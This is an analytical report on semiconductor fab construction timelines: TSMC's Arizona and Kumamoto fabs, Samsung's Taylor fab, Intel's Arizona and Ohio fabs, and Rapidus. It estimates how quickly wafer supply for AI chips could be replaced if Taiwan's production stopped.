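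Uncertainty makes the expected lag longer because accelerators have to wait for the slowest input. If wafers and packaging are each equally likely to take 30 or 42 months, independently of each other, each averages 36 months. But both will be ready at month 30 only a quarter of the time, so the expected lag for accelerators is 39 months. With five such inputs, it is nearly 42 months. Uncertainty adds less to the expected lag if the same problem, such as a shortage of construction workers, delays all the inputs.

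### Packaging or wafers?

A packaging plant takes almost as long to build in the United States as a fab. Amkor's 27 to 29 months in Arizona are close to the 30-month average that VerWey found for American fabs from the start of construction to production. The cleanroom in the first phase of Amkor's plant is not much smaller than a large new fab's.

Equipping the plant and raising its output should be easier. A packaging plant doesn't have to wait for EUV machines, although TSMC says testers are in short supply. A packaging plant is also cheaper. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, with 70 to 80 percent going to advanced processes and only 10 to 20 percent to packaging, testing, masks and other items combined.

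Engineers can also correct mistakes faster in packaging. If packaging and final tests take eight weeks and finding the cause of a fault takes four more, a plant could complete about four rounds of correction a year, compared with two or three in a fab.

Packaging capacity can grow quickly, as TSMC showed by nearly doubling its CoWoS capacity in 2025. By contrast, an analyst on the July call recalled a TSMC chart showing N3 and N5 capacity growing about 25 percent a year, and Wei replied only that the figure was now higher. TSMC expanded CoWoS in Taiwan with its own experts, so companies elsewhere would probably be slower.

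If companies started building fabs and packaging plants on the day Taiwan's output stopped, the packaging plants would probably be ready first, and wafer production would determine the delay. For fabs that already exist, packaging is the more urgent problem. If Taiwan had stopped in December 2026, Arizona could have kept making N4 wafers for as long as its materials held out, but Amkor's plant there would still have been more than a year from opening. Nvidia would have had to stockpile the wafers or compete for packaging in South Korea and at Intel. Packaging could also fall short again later, because Amkor's first phase is already full and TSMC plans to start installing machines in its third Arizona wafer fab in September 2027 (Chen 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*).

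## TSMC's Arizona fabs: planned and actual dates

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and said volume production began there in the fourth quarter of 2024, about four and a half years later. It started with an empty site and a process it already ran in Taiwan. The project is the closest thing to a trial of moving leading-edge production out of Taiwan. Its dates are unusually well documented because analysts ask about it on nearly every TSMC earnings call.

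In the table, "planned" marks the earliest target found for a step. A dash means there is no announced date.

| Fab and process | Announced | Groundbreaking | Structure complete | Tool move-in | First wafers | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, N4 | May 2020 | Planned 2021; began April 2021 | Topped out July 2022 | Planned about September 2022; first tools December 2022 | Test wafers April 2024 | Planned 2024; fourth quarter of 2024 |
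| Second, N3 | December 2022 | Under way by December 2022 | By April 2025 | Planned 2026; under way October 2026 | – | Planned 2026, later 2028; now third quarter of 2027 |
| Third, N2 and A16 | April 2024 | Planned 2025; April 2025 | – | Planned September 2027 | – | Planned by the end of the decade; unchanged |
| Fourth | March 2025 | Planned 2025; early work by April 2026 | – | – | – | – |
| Fifth | March 2025 | December 4, 2026 | – | – | – | – |

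### Was the first fab late?

In 2020 TSMC said only that production would begin in 2024, and TSMC (2022) repeated that date when the first tools reached Phoenix. The fab met that date. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* includes an early report of trouble that gives a more exact target, the first quarter of 2024, which would make the fab about three quarters late. In July 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, postponed the start to 2025. NIST, the US agency that handles the CHIPS Act grants, later expected high-volume production by the first half of 2025, and the fab beat that date.

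Some accounts say that volume production began in early 2025 rather than late 2024, probably because the news came out in January 2025, first from the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and then from TSMC. The difference of a few weeks hardly matters to a forecast. A more useful date for AI compute is October 2025, when Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona. That was about a year after TSMC's date for volume production and 65 months after TSMC announced the Arizona project.

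### Labor, permits and costs

The first delay was in construction. TechPowerUp reported that a shortage of workers during the pandemic was expected to push tool installation from about September 2022 into the first quarter of 2023. The first tools arrived in December 2022, so this stage slipped by three months or slightly more.

Installation went worse, with the fab taking 22 to 24 months from first tools to volume production, when about 15 would have been normal by the CSET estimate given earlier. Liu told analysts in July 2023 that Arizona had too few workers who knew how to install chip-fab equipment, and that TSMC was sending technicians from Taiwan. Local building unions opposed visas for them and didn't reach an agreement with the company until December. The shortage of these specialists probably delayed the first fab by seven to nine months, more than any other cause.

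Permits mostly affect when construction can start. Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit* reports that work on the third fab began within hours of approval, so TSMC had evidently been waiting for the permit. In mid-April 2025, Wei expected construction of the third and fourth fabs to start that year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps Up Overseas Expansion* (2025). Construction of the third started before the end of that month. But TSMC was still applying for permits for the fourth in January 2026 and had begun only initial work by April, as Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) reported.

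Permits can also slow a project after groundbreaking. Wei complained in January 2025 that every step in Arizona needed a permit, and that the work took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. He said TSMC had helped write 18,000 rules, which cost it $35 million. The later fabs can use the same rules, so TSMC shouldn't have to pay for most of that rule-writing again.

High costs make a company less eager to start building a fab, though they don't slow construction that is already under way. TSMC expected its growing overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points in their early years and 3 to 4 points later. In October 2026 it put the effect for that year at close to 2 points, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, which includes a transcript of the call. TSMC can easily afford this with a gross margin of 66 percent, but it still earns less on a wafer made in Arizona than on the same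 wafer made in Taiwan.

### The empty second fab

TSMC had begun building its second fab by December 2022 and planned to make 3-nanometer chips there in 2026. In January 2024 Liu moved the date to 2027 or 2028 and said that the choice of process would depend partly on how much the US government was willing to pay. NIST's schedule then had production starting in 2028.

Demand for AI chips brought the date forward again. In April 2025 Wei said that construction was finished and production could start at least a couple of quarters early. In January 2026 TSMC gave a production start in the second half of 2027, citing strong customer demand. By October it was installing tools and had settled on the third quarter of 2027.

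The building therefore stood without production tools for at least nine months after April 2025, and possibly for as long as 18. Some of that time may have been necessary, because a company can call construction complete while crews are still fitting out the cleanroom. If that work took six months and the tools were available, TSMC could have started installing them in October 2025. The current schedule allows 9 to 11 months from October 2026 to volume production. At that pace, production would have started between July and September 2026, within the original plan. On these assumptions, TSMC's choices account for about a year of the delay.

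An American fab needs less time than the second fab's 55 to 57 months from the start of construction to volume production.

### Can TSMC repeat a build in two years?

The dates for TSMC's Arizona fabs don't support press reports that the company now needs only about two years for each further fab, if those two years run to volume production.

| Fab | Groundbreaking to first tools | First tools to volume production | Total |
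|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 months | 22–24 months | 42–44 months |
| Second | Up to 46 months | 9–11 months (planned) | 55–57 months (planned) |
| Third | 29 months (planned) | 9–24 months (estimate) | 38–53 months (estimate) |

The second fab's figures assume that construction began in December 2022, when TSMC announced that it was under way, and that tools started arriving in October 2026. The intervals would change if either happened earlier. The third fab would reach volume production in mid-2028 if it matched the second fab's planned pace after tool move-in, or in the autumn of 2029 if it matched the first fab's actual pace. This estimated range fits TSMC's target of the end of the decade.

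Two years is closer to the time TSMC needs for the building alone. The second fab's structure took about 28 months, and the third fab should be ready for tools after 29. That is nine months longer than the first fab took, despite TSMC's added experience. The third building may be larger or more complicated. The first fab's tools may also have arrived while much of its cleanroom was unfinished, since TSMC held a ceremony for them with President Biden and had good reason to keep to the date.

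Experience seems to save the most time after tool move-in. The second fab is scheduled to go from tool move-in to volume production in 9 to 11 months, about half the time the first fab took. TSMC said in April 2026 that it had gained a lot of experience in Arizona and had "much more confidence than last year". But the second fab hasn't reached volume production yet, and the schedule is tight for equipping a whole fab and qualifying its process.

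TSMC's first American fab took about two years to build. TSMC founded WaferTech, in Camas, Washington, as a joint venture with several customers in 1996, and the fab began production in 1998. It was much simpler than the Arizona fabs, using 8-inch wafers and no EUV machines. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said in 2022 that chips from Camas still cost about 50 percent more than chips from Taiwan, and that he had been naive to expect otherwise. He had hoped to build more fabs in the United States, but TSMC didn't try again for more than 20 years.

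TSMC has given no production date for the fifth fab. If the fab keeps to the pace estimated for the third, it will reach volume production between early 2030 and the spring of 2031. If it took two years, it would be ready in December 2028. A forecast that uses the two-year claim would therefore date the fab's output 14 to 29 months earlier than one that uses the third fab's estimated pace.

Building several fabs at once may slow all of them. In December 2026 TSMC had its third, fourth and fifth Arizona fabs and a packaging plant under construction. EconoTimes reports that the Arizona expansion should involve 12,000 to 15,000 construction workers. Building a large fab in 24 months takes an average of about 9,000 workers, so if the reported figure is the number on site at one time, it would be enough for only one or two fabs on that schedule.

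Plans beyond the fifth fab are too vague to count as capacity in a forecast. TSMC's Arizona page lists six logic fabs, two packaging plants and a research center in its current plans. In July 2026 the company raised its investment by $100 billion, to $265 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) lists four more facilities, or 12 altogether. But when two analysts on the July call asked for a schedule, Wei said it would depend on the market and customer demand, and that he had no firm dates to give.

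President Trump said at the December groundbreaking that TSMC's investment was $365 billion, but GeekRadar reports that the company corrected him. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) lists the processes planned for the enlarged site, from 4-nanometer to A14. AMD wants to be among the first to use A14 there, but nobody has said what year that will be possible.

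### Yields in Arizona

In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, the president of TSMC's American division, said in a webinar that the first fab's yield was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Bloomberg reported the remark, and people have since cited it as proof that TSMC can make chips as well in the United States as in Taiwan.

Cassidy didn't name the chip or give either yield, so the size of Arizona's advantage is unclear. If defects are random, yields of 90 percent in Taiwan and 94 percent in Arizona on a 1 cm² die would mean that Arizona had 41 percent fewer defects per square centimeter. Yields of 60 and 64 percent on an 8 cm² die would mean only 13 percent fewer.

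He also didn't say which Taiwanese lines he was comparing, or how many wafers the figure covered. In October 2024 the fab had at most just begun volume production, so its engineers could still give each batch a lot of attention. Its tools were also new, while some of the Taiwanese lines had been running since 2020. An advantage measured under those conditions might not last once the fab is running at full capacity.

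In January 2026, after the fab had been in volume production for a year, Wei made the more modest claim that "even the yield or defect density is almost equal to Taiwan". City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* and In Business Phoenix's *High-Volume Chip Producer TSMC Arizona* both call the yield comparable to Taiwan's, but the second is TSMC's own account and the first probably relies on the company too. There is no independent measurement of the yield. But Apple, Nvidia and AMD all buy wafers from the fab, and they would be unlikely to praise the site and plan new products for it if the yield were poor.

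Equal yields are therefore a reasonable assumption for N4 in Arizona. They are a fair guess for N3, which will be almost five years old when the second fab starts making it. The assumption is less safe for the third fab, because N2 uses a new type of transistor and will be only about three or four years old when production starts there.

### How many wafers?

TSMC's 2020 plan was for 20,000 wafers a month. In December 2022 it said the first two fabs would together make more than 600,000 a year, or 50,000 a month. It doesn't publish how many wafers it actually starts in Arizona, and on its website it promises only "tens of thousands" a month from the site.

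Apple's orders allow a rough check on the fab's total output. GeekRadar quotes Apple as saying that the Arizona fab is making more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, including some for iPhones, iPads and watches. Apple doesn't give the chips' sizes, but assuming 0.1 defects per cm², a wafer yields about 580 good chips of 1 cm² or 1,250 of 0.5 cm². Making 100 million in a year would then take about 7,000 to 14,000 wafers a month. Apple is the fab's largest customer, and Nvidia and AMD also have chips made there, so a total of around 20,000 wafers a month is plausible.

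Epoch AI's figures imply that TSMC made 227,000 to 277,000 wafers a month at 3 to 5 nanometers in 2025. If Arizona was making 20,000 of them, its share was 7 to 9 percent. By the end of 2026, TSMC may also have capacity for 90,000 N2 wafers a month, all of it in Taiwan, which would lower Arizona's share to 5 or 6 percent. In 张's transcript, Wei expects the N2 family's annual capacity to more than double in 2027. Even if the second Arizona fab filled up quickly and brought the site to 50,000 wafers a month, Arizona would have little more than a tenth of TSMC's leading-edge capacity.

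TSMC expects Arizona to have about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometer and newer processes once the site is complete. An analyst asked in January 2026 when that would be, and Wei didn't give a date. In October he said that TSMC would add five or six plants abroad over the next few years, compared with 13 in Taiwan. Arizona would therefore have to replace a Taiwanese output that is growing along with its own.

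The figures look better for AI chips alone. At 20,000 wafers a month, the first fab could make about 60 percent of the wafers that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used for AI chips in 2025, but not while Apple takes between a third and two thirds of its output. In a crisis, the US government might pressure Apple to give up that capacity, or Nvidia might pay Apple for it. Either would add more AI wafers within months than a new fab could add in three years, although the chips would still need packaging outside Taiwan.

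### What was necessary and what TSMC chose

Adding the fastest completed or planned stages gives a rough minimum of 29 to 31 months from groundbreaking to volume production. The first fab took 20 months to get from groundbreaking to its first tools, and the second is due to take 9 to 11 months from tools to volume production. Since the first fab's cleanroom was probably only partly ready for tools, three years is a safer figure for an experienced TSMC team that already has permits and equipment.

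By that standard, the first fab took six to eight months longer than it had to, mainly because there weren't enough installers. The second will have taken 19 to 21 months longer than it had to. About a year of that was spent waiting for tools, and the rest came from building the structure more slowly than the first fab's, at a time when customers weren't yet asking for more American capacity. These estimates rest on a few public dates, and each could be off by several months.

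Taiwan's government also limits which processes TSMC can take abroad. Under a policy known as N-1, TSMC's overseas fabs must stay at least one generation behind its newest process in Taiwan. In 2025 the legislature changed the Industrial Innovation Act to give the government firmer legal grounds for refusing overseas investments. Officials have since described a stricter version of the policy, N-2, which would require a two-generation gap.

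The N-1 rule can't explain the dates of the first two fabs, because neither fab was ready when the rule first allowed it to start production. TSMC could make N4 in Arizona once N3 entered volume production in Taiwan in late 2022, but it started about two years later. N2 entered volume production in Taiwan at the end of 2025, which allowed TSMC to make N3 in Arizona almost two years before N3 production is due to start there.

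The third fab could be different. If A16 counts as a new generation, the N-1 rule allows TSMC to make N2 chips abroad once A16 is in volume production, which TSMC planned for the second half of 2026. If it doesn't, TSMC has to wait for A14 in 2028, about when the third fab could first be ready. An N-2 rule could delay N2 production abroad further, perhaps past the end of the decade. Forecasters who include 2-nanometer wafers from Arizona before 2030 should state which version of the rule they assume.

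After losing Taiwan, TSMC would no longer wait for customers or subsidies, so most of the second fab's extra time would disappear. The shortage of installers would get worse, because the technicians who made up for it at the first fab came from Taiwan. If Taiwan's fabs were lost before TSMC had transferred N2 to the third Arizona fab, TSMC would have no working N2 line left to copy, even if the government lifted the export rule the same day.

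## Samsung, Intel, Rapidus and TSMC Japan: what other projects show

TSMC went to Arizona with a process that already worked and engineers it could send from Taiwan, and its first fab there still took four and a half years. Other companies started with less. Samsung put up a building in Texas before it had customers. Intel built fabs for a process it was still developing. Rapidus, which eight Japanese companies set up in 2022, had never made a chip. TSMC had an easier job in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, where it built a fab for processes that were roughly ten years old. Four things help to explain how each project went: whether the process was mature, whether experienced staff were available, whether a customer had committed to buying the output, and which stage slipped.

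### Kumamoto: an old process with customers waiting

TSMC and Sony announced the first Kumamoto fab in November 2021 and promised production by the end of 2024. Contractors began work in April 2022 and built around the clock. TSMC opened the fab in February 2024 and started volume production that December, on schedule. That was 37 months after the announcement and 32 months after construction began.

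TSMC had almost everything in its favor in Japan. The fab makes chips on 28/22-nanometer and 16/12-nanometer processes, which don't need EUV machines. TSMC had been making 28-nanometer chips since 2011. Sony, a part-owner of the fab, wanted the chips for its camera sensors and already ran a sensor factory next door. About 400 of the 1,700 planned staff came from TSMC in Taiwan and another 200 from Sony. Japan's government contributed up to 476 billion yen.

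Kumamoto is therefore weak evidence of how long a leading-edge fab takes, but better evidence that a fab outside Taiwan doesn't have to be slow to build. TSMC's first Arizona fab took 10 to 12 months longer than Kumamoto to go from groundbreaking to volume production. Arizona's harder manufacturing process probably explains only part of that difference, since the project was also short of people who could install the machines.

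TSMC planned to start building its second Kumamoto fab by the end of 2024 but didn't begin until October 2025. Wei blamed traffic around the site. Weak demand for the 6- and 7-nanometer chips TSMC had planned to make there is a more likely reason, because in February 2026 the company said it would make 3-nanometer chips there instead.

### Taylor: a building without customers

In November 2021, Samsung announced a $17 billion fab in Taylor, Texas, and planned to start production in the second half of 2024 using a process of about 4 nanometers. Samsung has made chips in nearby Austin since the 1990s, so it knew the area and had local staff, but it had made nothing more advanced than 14-nanometer chips there.

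Reuters reported in October 2024 that Samsung had put off taking ASML's machines for its Taylor fab because it had no major customer. By March 2025 the building was about 92 percent complete, according to Nikkei Asia. Samsung had also decided that the fab would use its 2-nanometer process, which it hadn't yet brought into mass production even in South Korea. In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for its AI6 chips, which gave Samsung a reason to equip the fab.

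Reports since then conflict. *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) reported in September 2026 that production had already started. Two months later, *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December* (Wang, 2026) reported that Samsung was still installing and testing equipment, with trial runs across the fab possible in mid-to-late December and commercial production in 2027. The later report is more specific and probably more accurate. Both could be right if Samsung ran a few wafers in September through the part of the line that was ready.

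EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* (2026) dates full-scale production to early 2027, which is hard to reconcile with trial runs in December. At the usual 14 to 20 weeks in the fab, wafers started in the second half of December would come out between late March and May. To meet the early 2027 date, Samsung would have to fill the line before seeing the results of its trial. Forecasters should use "2027" for full-scale production and treat the early part of the year as the start of the ramp.

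Chip designers were wary of Samsung's newest processes because of their low yields, so an immature process was probably one reason Samsung lacked customers and the building stood empty. Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, argues that whether Samsung can turn its first big orders into a wider recovery also depends on yield and stable output at Taylor. The first fab's planned capacity is already fully assigned, according to EconoTimes, and the second isn't due to reach mass production until 2030.

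### Intel's twin fabs in Arizona

On September 24, 2021, Intel broke ground on two fabs, Fab 52 and Fab 62, in Chandler, Arizona. Intel (2021) expected them to be "fully operational in 2024" and to make chips on its 20A process. Intel canceled 20A in mid-2024 and went straight to the next process, 18A.

Intel announced in spring 2025 that Fab 52 had processed its first wafers, but planned to begin 18A volume production in Oregon before Arizona. heise's *Manufacturing process 18A* dates the start of mass production at Fab 52 to July 2025. In October, Intel (2025) called the fab "fully operational" but expected high-volume production later that year. Measured from the end of 2024, Fab 52 was 7 to 12 months late, depending on which date counts as the start of production. The fab was still being equipped when heise visited in October and saw empty floor space for more EUV machines, and workers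 assembling equipment a few meters from wafers in production.

The process is the most likely cause of the delay, because Intel had no process to run in Fab 52 in 2024. The building or its machines may have been late too, but Intel had little reason to hurry them. Fab 52 otherwise had two advantages. Intel had developed and qualified 18A in Oregon, so engineers in Arizona had a working line to copy. Intel also needed the fab for its own laptop and server processors, so it didn't have to win over outside chip designers first, as Samsung did in Taylor. *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Intel's work for outside customers was still unfinished in October 2026, a year after Fab 52 opened.

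Fab 62 is the most useful comparison in this group because Intel started it on the same day and the same campus as Fab 52, and NIST funded both under the same award. Yet Intel only began installing production tools in Fab 62 in October 2026 and expects mass production by late 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. That is three years after Fab 52 and about four years after the original date for Fab 62.

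Intel had slowed work on Fab 62 for more than a year while it waited to confirm that it needed the capacity, according to Focal News' *Intel Resumes Construction on Fab 62 in Chandler, Targets 2028 Production* (2026). The rest of the gap probably exists because Intel was short of money and chose to equip one fab before the other. Permits, local labor and the state of 18A can't explain much of it, because Fab 52 faced the same conditions next door.

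### Ohio: a site that Intel slowed down

Intel announced two more fabs, near New Albany, Ohio, in January 2022 and broke ground that September. It first planned to start production in 2025, then in 2027, according to the construction magazine ENR. In February 2025 Intel delayed the project again. Its *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update* (2025) gives 2030 for finishing the first fab, 2030 or 2031 for starting operations there, and 2032 for starting operations at the second.

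The same update shows how slowly Intel was building. By January 2025, 28 months after groundbreaking, crews had worked 6.4 million hours on the site, equivalent to about 1,400 people working full-time over that period. That is at most about a fifth of the work that Blaschitz estimates for one large fab, and Intel was building two. Crews had only recently finished the basement level. They were still putting up the steel frame in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel’s Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31* (2026).

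Intel said it wanted to match the fabs to demand and manage its capital responsibly. Shipkowski (2025), in *Intel was set to open a multibillion-dollar Ohio semiconductor plant in 2025*, also mentions financial concerns and the departure of Intel's chief executive. Subsidies were too small to change the decision. The US government had set aside at least $1.5 billion for Ohio, about 5 percent of the project's $28 billion cost.

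Demand then recovered, and in July 2026 Lip-Bu Tan said it was outpacing Intel's growing supply (Kovar, 2026, *Intel CEO*). *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (Vugrincic, 2026) reported a month later that Intel still expected to open the Ohio site by 2031. Intel restarted Fab 62 first, which makes sense because a finished building that only needs machines can meet new demand sooner than one still under construction.

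### Rapidus: a new company with a licensed process

Rapidus licensed a 2-nanometer process from IBM in December 2022 and targeted mass production in 2027. It broke ground in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido, in September 2023. Its first EUV machine arrived in December 2024, its pilot line started in April 2025, and it showed working transistors that July.

Rapidus built its fab quickly. The first EUV machine arrived 15 months after groundbreaking, while TSMC's first Arizona fab waited 20 months for its first tools. But a company can make up for inexperience with money and good contractors more easily in construction than in raising the yield. IBM had made its 2-nanometer chips only on a research line in Albany, New York, and had never mass-produced them, so Rapidus has no high-volume fab to copy. It sent more than 100 engineers to Albany to learn the process. Before TSMC came to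 Kumamoto, the most advanced logic chips made in Japan were about 40 nanometers, so few people in the country have experience with anything close to 2 nanometers.

Rapidus hopes to learn faster by processing wafers one at a time at every step instead of in batches. This shortens the wait for results and gives engineers more data on each wafer. It could help, but Intel needed more than a year after 18A's first volume production to approach normal yields, even with decades of experience and its own development fab.

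In early 2026 Rapidus was aiming to start production in the second half of Japan's 2027 fiscal year, which runs from October 2027 to March 2028. Several companies had shown interest, but none had publicly committed to a large order. The Japanese government is covering most of the cost, with about 2.9 trillion yen planned by the end of that fiscal year. That money can keep the project going for a while without customers, whereas neither Samsung nor Intel was willing to keep going without them. A forecaster can find the start date plausible and still expect very few working large dies in 2028.

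### Customers cost years, new processes cost months

The table favors the companies by measuring each delay from the end of the first target period, so a fab promised for 2024 counts as late only from January 2025.

| Fab | Mature process | Experienced staff | Committed customer | First target | Actual or latest date | Slip | Stage that slipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Kumamoto, first fab | Yes | Yes | Yes | End of 2024 | December 2024 | None | None |
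| Intel Fab 52, Arizona | No | Yes | Yes, Intel itself | 2024 | July–December 2025 | 7–12 months | Process development |
| Samsung Taylor, first fab | No | Partly | Not until July 2025 | Second half of 2024 | 2027 | 2–3 years | Tool installation |
| Intel Fab 62, Arizona | Not until 2025 | Yes | Not at first | 2024 | Late 2028 | About 4 years | Tool installation |
| Intel Ohio, first fab | No | Few nearby | No | 2025 | 2030–2031 | 5–6 years | Building |
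| Rapidus, Hokkaido | No | Few | No large order by early 2026 | 2027 | October 2027–March 2028 | 0–3 months so far | None yet |

The longest delays all happened at fabs whose owners didn't have enough orders to justify the spending. Intel did want the output of Fab 52, but an unfinished manufacturing process delayed the fab by up to a year. Construction caused the delay only at the Ohio site, where Intel chose to build slowly.

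TSMC is probably better than other companies at building fabs. The one project that finished on time was TSMC's, and its first Arizona fab also met its original date. But skill can't be the whole explanation, because TSMC's second fabs in both Arizona and Kumamoto fell behind their first schedules when demand was weak. Timing also varied within Intel, by about three years between its twin fabs in Chandler.

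### Why the sample is weak

Six fabs are a small sample, and three of them belong to Intel. Intel's financial crisis delayed both Fab 62 and Ohio, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The processes range from 28 nanometers to 2. Kumamoto had an older process, no need for EUV machines and stronger customers than the other projects, so we can't tell how much each contributed to its speed.

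All six projects have had government money or the promise of it, which may have distorted their first dates. When Intel (2021) announced that its Arizona fabs would be running in 2024, it also urged Congress, in the same press release, to pass a bill funding chip manufacturing. A company asking for subsidies has good reason to promise an early opening. If companies often do this, part of the measured slip comes from optimistic promises, and a forecaster who starts from a more realistic date should add less time to it.

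Canceled projects are the biggest omission from any average of how late fabs open, because they never get an opening date. Intel canceled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity, according to *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). The canceled projects included a pair of fabs in Magdeburg, Germany, which Intel announced in March 2022 for production in 2027 and abandoned in July 2025. For a 2022 forecast that counted on their output, the cancellation caused a larger error than any delay in the table would have.

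### Turning the cases into a base rate

A base rate is how similar past projects turned out, which a forecaster can use as a starting point before looking at the details of a new one. The sample should also include TSMC's first two Arizona fabs. The first had no delay by the rule used here, and the second is due 7 to 9 months after the end of its original target year. Rapidus can't be included until its target date arrives.

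The answer depends heavily on which projects count:

| Projects included | Average slip | Median slip |
|---|---|---|
| Three fabs already in volume production | 2–4 months | None |
| Those three, plus four on their latest schedules | 21–25 months | 7–12 months |
| All seven, plus Magdeburg as a canceled project | Can't be calculated | 16–24 months |

The first row understates delays because the late fabs haven't opened yet. The second row is the best single estimate of how far leading-edge projects typically slip. The median delay is most of a year, and some very long delays raise the average to about two years. The median can also include a canceled project by counting it as later than all the others.

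Choosing a slip that fits the project is better still. Suppose a company announces in January 2027 that a new fab will reach volume production "in 2030", so the slip is counted from December 2030. If the process already runs elsewhere and customers have signed, a slip of 0 to 9 months gives a date between December 2030 and September 2031. If the company needs the chips itself but is still developing the process, a slip of 7 to 12 months gives July to December 2031. If the fab doesn't have enough orders, the cases suggest a slip of two to six years, to between the end of 2032 and the end of 2036, and a substantial chance that it never opens.

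The total time from announcement to volume production is a useful check on a company's promised schedule. TSMC's first Arizona fab took 53 to 55 months, and Intel's Fab 52, announced in March 2021, took 52 to 57. These are the only two completed leading-edge fabs in the sample, and their owners used different processes and had different problems. Samsung's original plan for Taylor allowed at most 37 months, which only Kumamoto has matched. For a leading-edge fab on a new site outside Taiwan, about four and a half years is a better estimate than a promise that short, before adding any delay for missing customers.

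An estimate of the lag after a loss of Taiwan should include the time Samsung and Intel need once they decide to go ahead, but not the years they spent waiting for orders, as with TSMC's second Arizona fab. If Samsung starts commercial production in Taylor in 2027, it will have taken 18 to 29 months from the Tesla contract. Intel has allowed 24 to 26 months from the first tools in Fab 62 to mass production. Both companies began with a finished or nearly finished building, which leaves roughly one and a half to two and a half years for equipping a fab and starting production. Empty buildings like these could shorten the lag considerably, but Samsung and Intel are now equipping theirs to meet existing demand.

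## Putting an estimate together, and what published estimates assume

If Taiwan's fabs stopped, fabs already running elsewhere could switch from phone chips to AI chips within months. Fabs under construction would add output over the following years, and a fab not yet started would need at least about three years. A single number of years leaves out these differences. A supply curve, which gives the expected output at each date, lets a forecaster read off the lag for any level of output.

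Suppose Taiwan's output stops for good at the start of January 2027. Chiam and colleagues expected phones to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026 and AI to use just under 60 percent of all N3 output. Since phones can't account for more than the other 40 percent or so, AI would get at least 50,000 N3 wafers a month, including those for server processors and networking chips. Blackwell accelerators use N4 wafers on top of that, so a reasonable guess is that AI companies would lose about 80,000 wafers a month. The four largest buyers used 32,000 to 35,000 a month in 2025, although that figure leaves out some of the supporting chips.

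### Where replacement wafers would come from

AI companies could get extra wafers soonest by taking over the 7,000 to 14,000 a month that Apple probably uses at TSMC's first Arizona fab. The first extra Blackwell wafers would leave the fab three to five months after the switch.

Samsung and Intel have more capacity but few AI designs to run on it. Epoch AI's figures leave 13,000 to 44,000 wafers a month at 3 to 5 nanometers for all manufacturers other than TSMC in 2025, and Intel's 18A lines have since added up to 15,000. Phones, laptops and servers would still need some of these wafers, and early yields on large dies would be lower than TSMC's. A line's contribution is

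AI wafers = capacity × share given to AI × yield relative to a mature TSMC line

If Samsung and Intel together made 40,000 wafers a month, used half of them for AI chips, and got half of TSMC's yield, they would contribute the equivalent of 10,000 TSMC wafers a month for AI. Most of that output would arrive after two to three years, once designers had redesigned their chips.

A wafer moved from phones to AI also yields fewer accelerators than its size suggests. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the phone industry's N3 wafers to AI in 2026, about 109,000 wafers, would give Nvidia roughly 0.7 million more Rubin accelerators, or about six per wafer. A wafer from a mature process should hold several times that many good compute dies. The difference is probably because each Rubin system also needs N3 processors and networking chips. Fewer phone wafers will also be left to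 move if AI takes 86 percent of N3 output in 2027, as Chiam and colleagues expect.

Five leading-edge fabs outside Taiwan are far enough along to add output within a few years: TSMC's second and third in Arizona and its second in Kumamoto, Samsung's first in Taylor, and Intel's Fab 62. Their owners have published few capacity figures. An assumption of 30,000 wafers a month per fab is close to the average for advanced logic.

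The fourth and fifth Arizona fabs are better treated as new fabs, because TSMC has barely started them.

### Adding up the steps for a new fab

The times for construction, installation and qualification add up, while the wait for tools overlaps with construction. The date of volume production is therefore

volume production = max(permits + construction, wait for tools) + installation and qualification

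| Step, in months | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and design | 4 | 10 | 18 |
| Construction until tools can move in | 20 | 24 | 29 |
| Wait for tools, counted from the loss | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Tool move-in to volume production | 9 | 14 | 23 |
| Volume production to full capacity | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| **Volume production begins** | **33** | **48** | **71** |
| **Full capacity** | **45** | **66** | **95** |

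The construction times come from the first Arizona fab, Exyte's figure for the United States and the plan for the third Arizona fab. For the step after tool move-in, the fast value is TSMC's plan for its second Arizona fab and the slow value is the time the first one took. The times for permits and tools are guesses about an emergency. The fast case assumes permit waivers and a place near the front of the queue for tools, while the slow case assumes ordinary American permits and a tool shortage. In the middle case the tools are available in month 30 but the building isn't ready until month 34, so construction determines when tool move-in can begin.

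### A worked example

The next table shows how many AI wafers per month each source adds to what fabs outside Taiwan were already supplying. For the half-built and new fabs, the low, middle and high cases assume that AI gets 40, 50 and 70 percent of the wafers, and that yields are 60, 80 and 90 percent of a mature TSMC line's. Output from these fabs rises evenly between the two months shown.

| Source | Low | Middle | High |
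|---|---|---|---|
| First Arizona fab, switched to AI | 5,000 from month 12 | 10,000 from month 8 | 14,000 from month 5 |
| Samsung's and Intel's existing lines | 4,000 from month 36 | 10,000 from month 30 | 20,000 from month 24 |
| Fabs under construction | 3 fabs: 22,000, months 24–66 | 5 fabs: 60,000, months 15–48 | 5 fabs: 95,000, months 9–36 |
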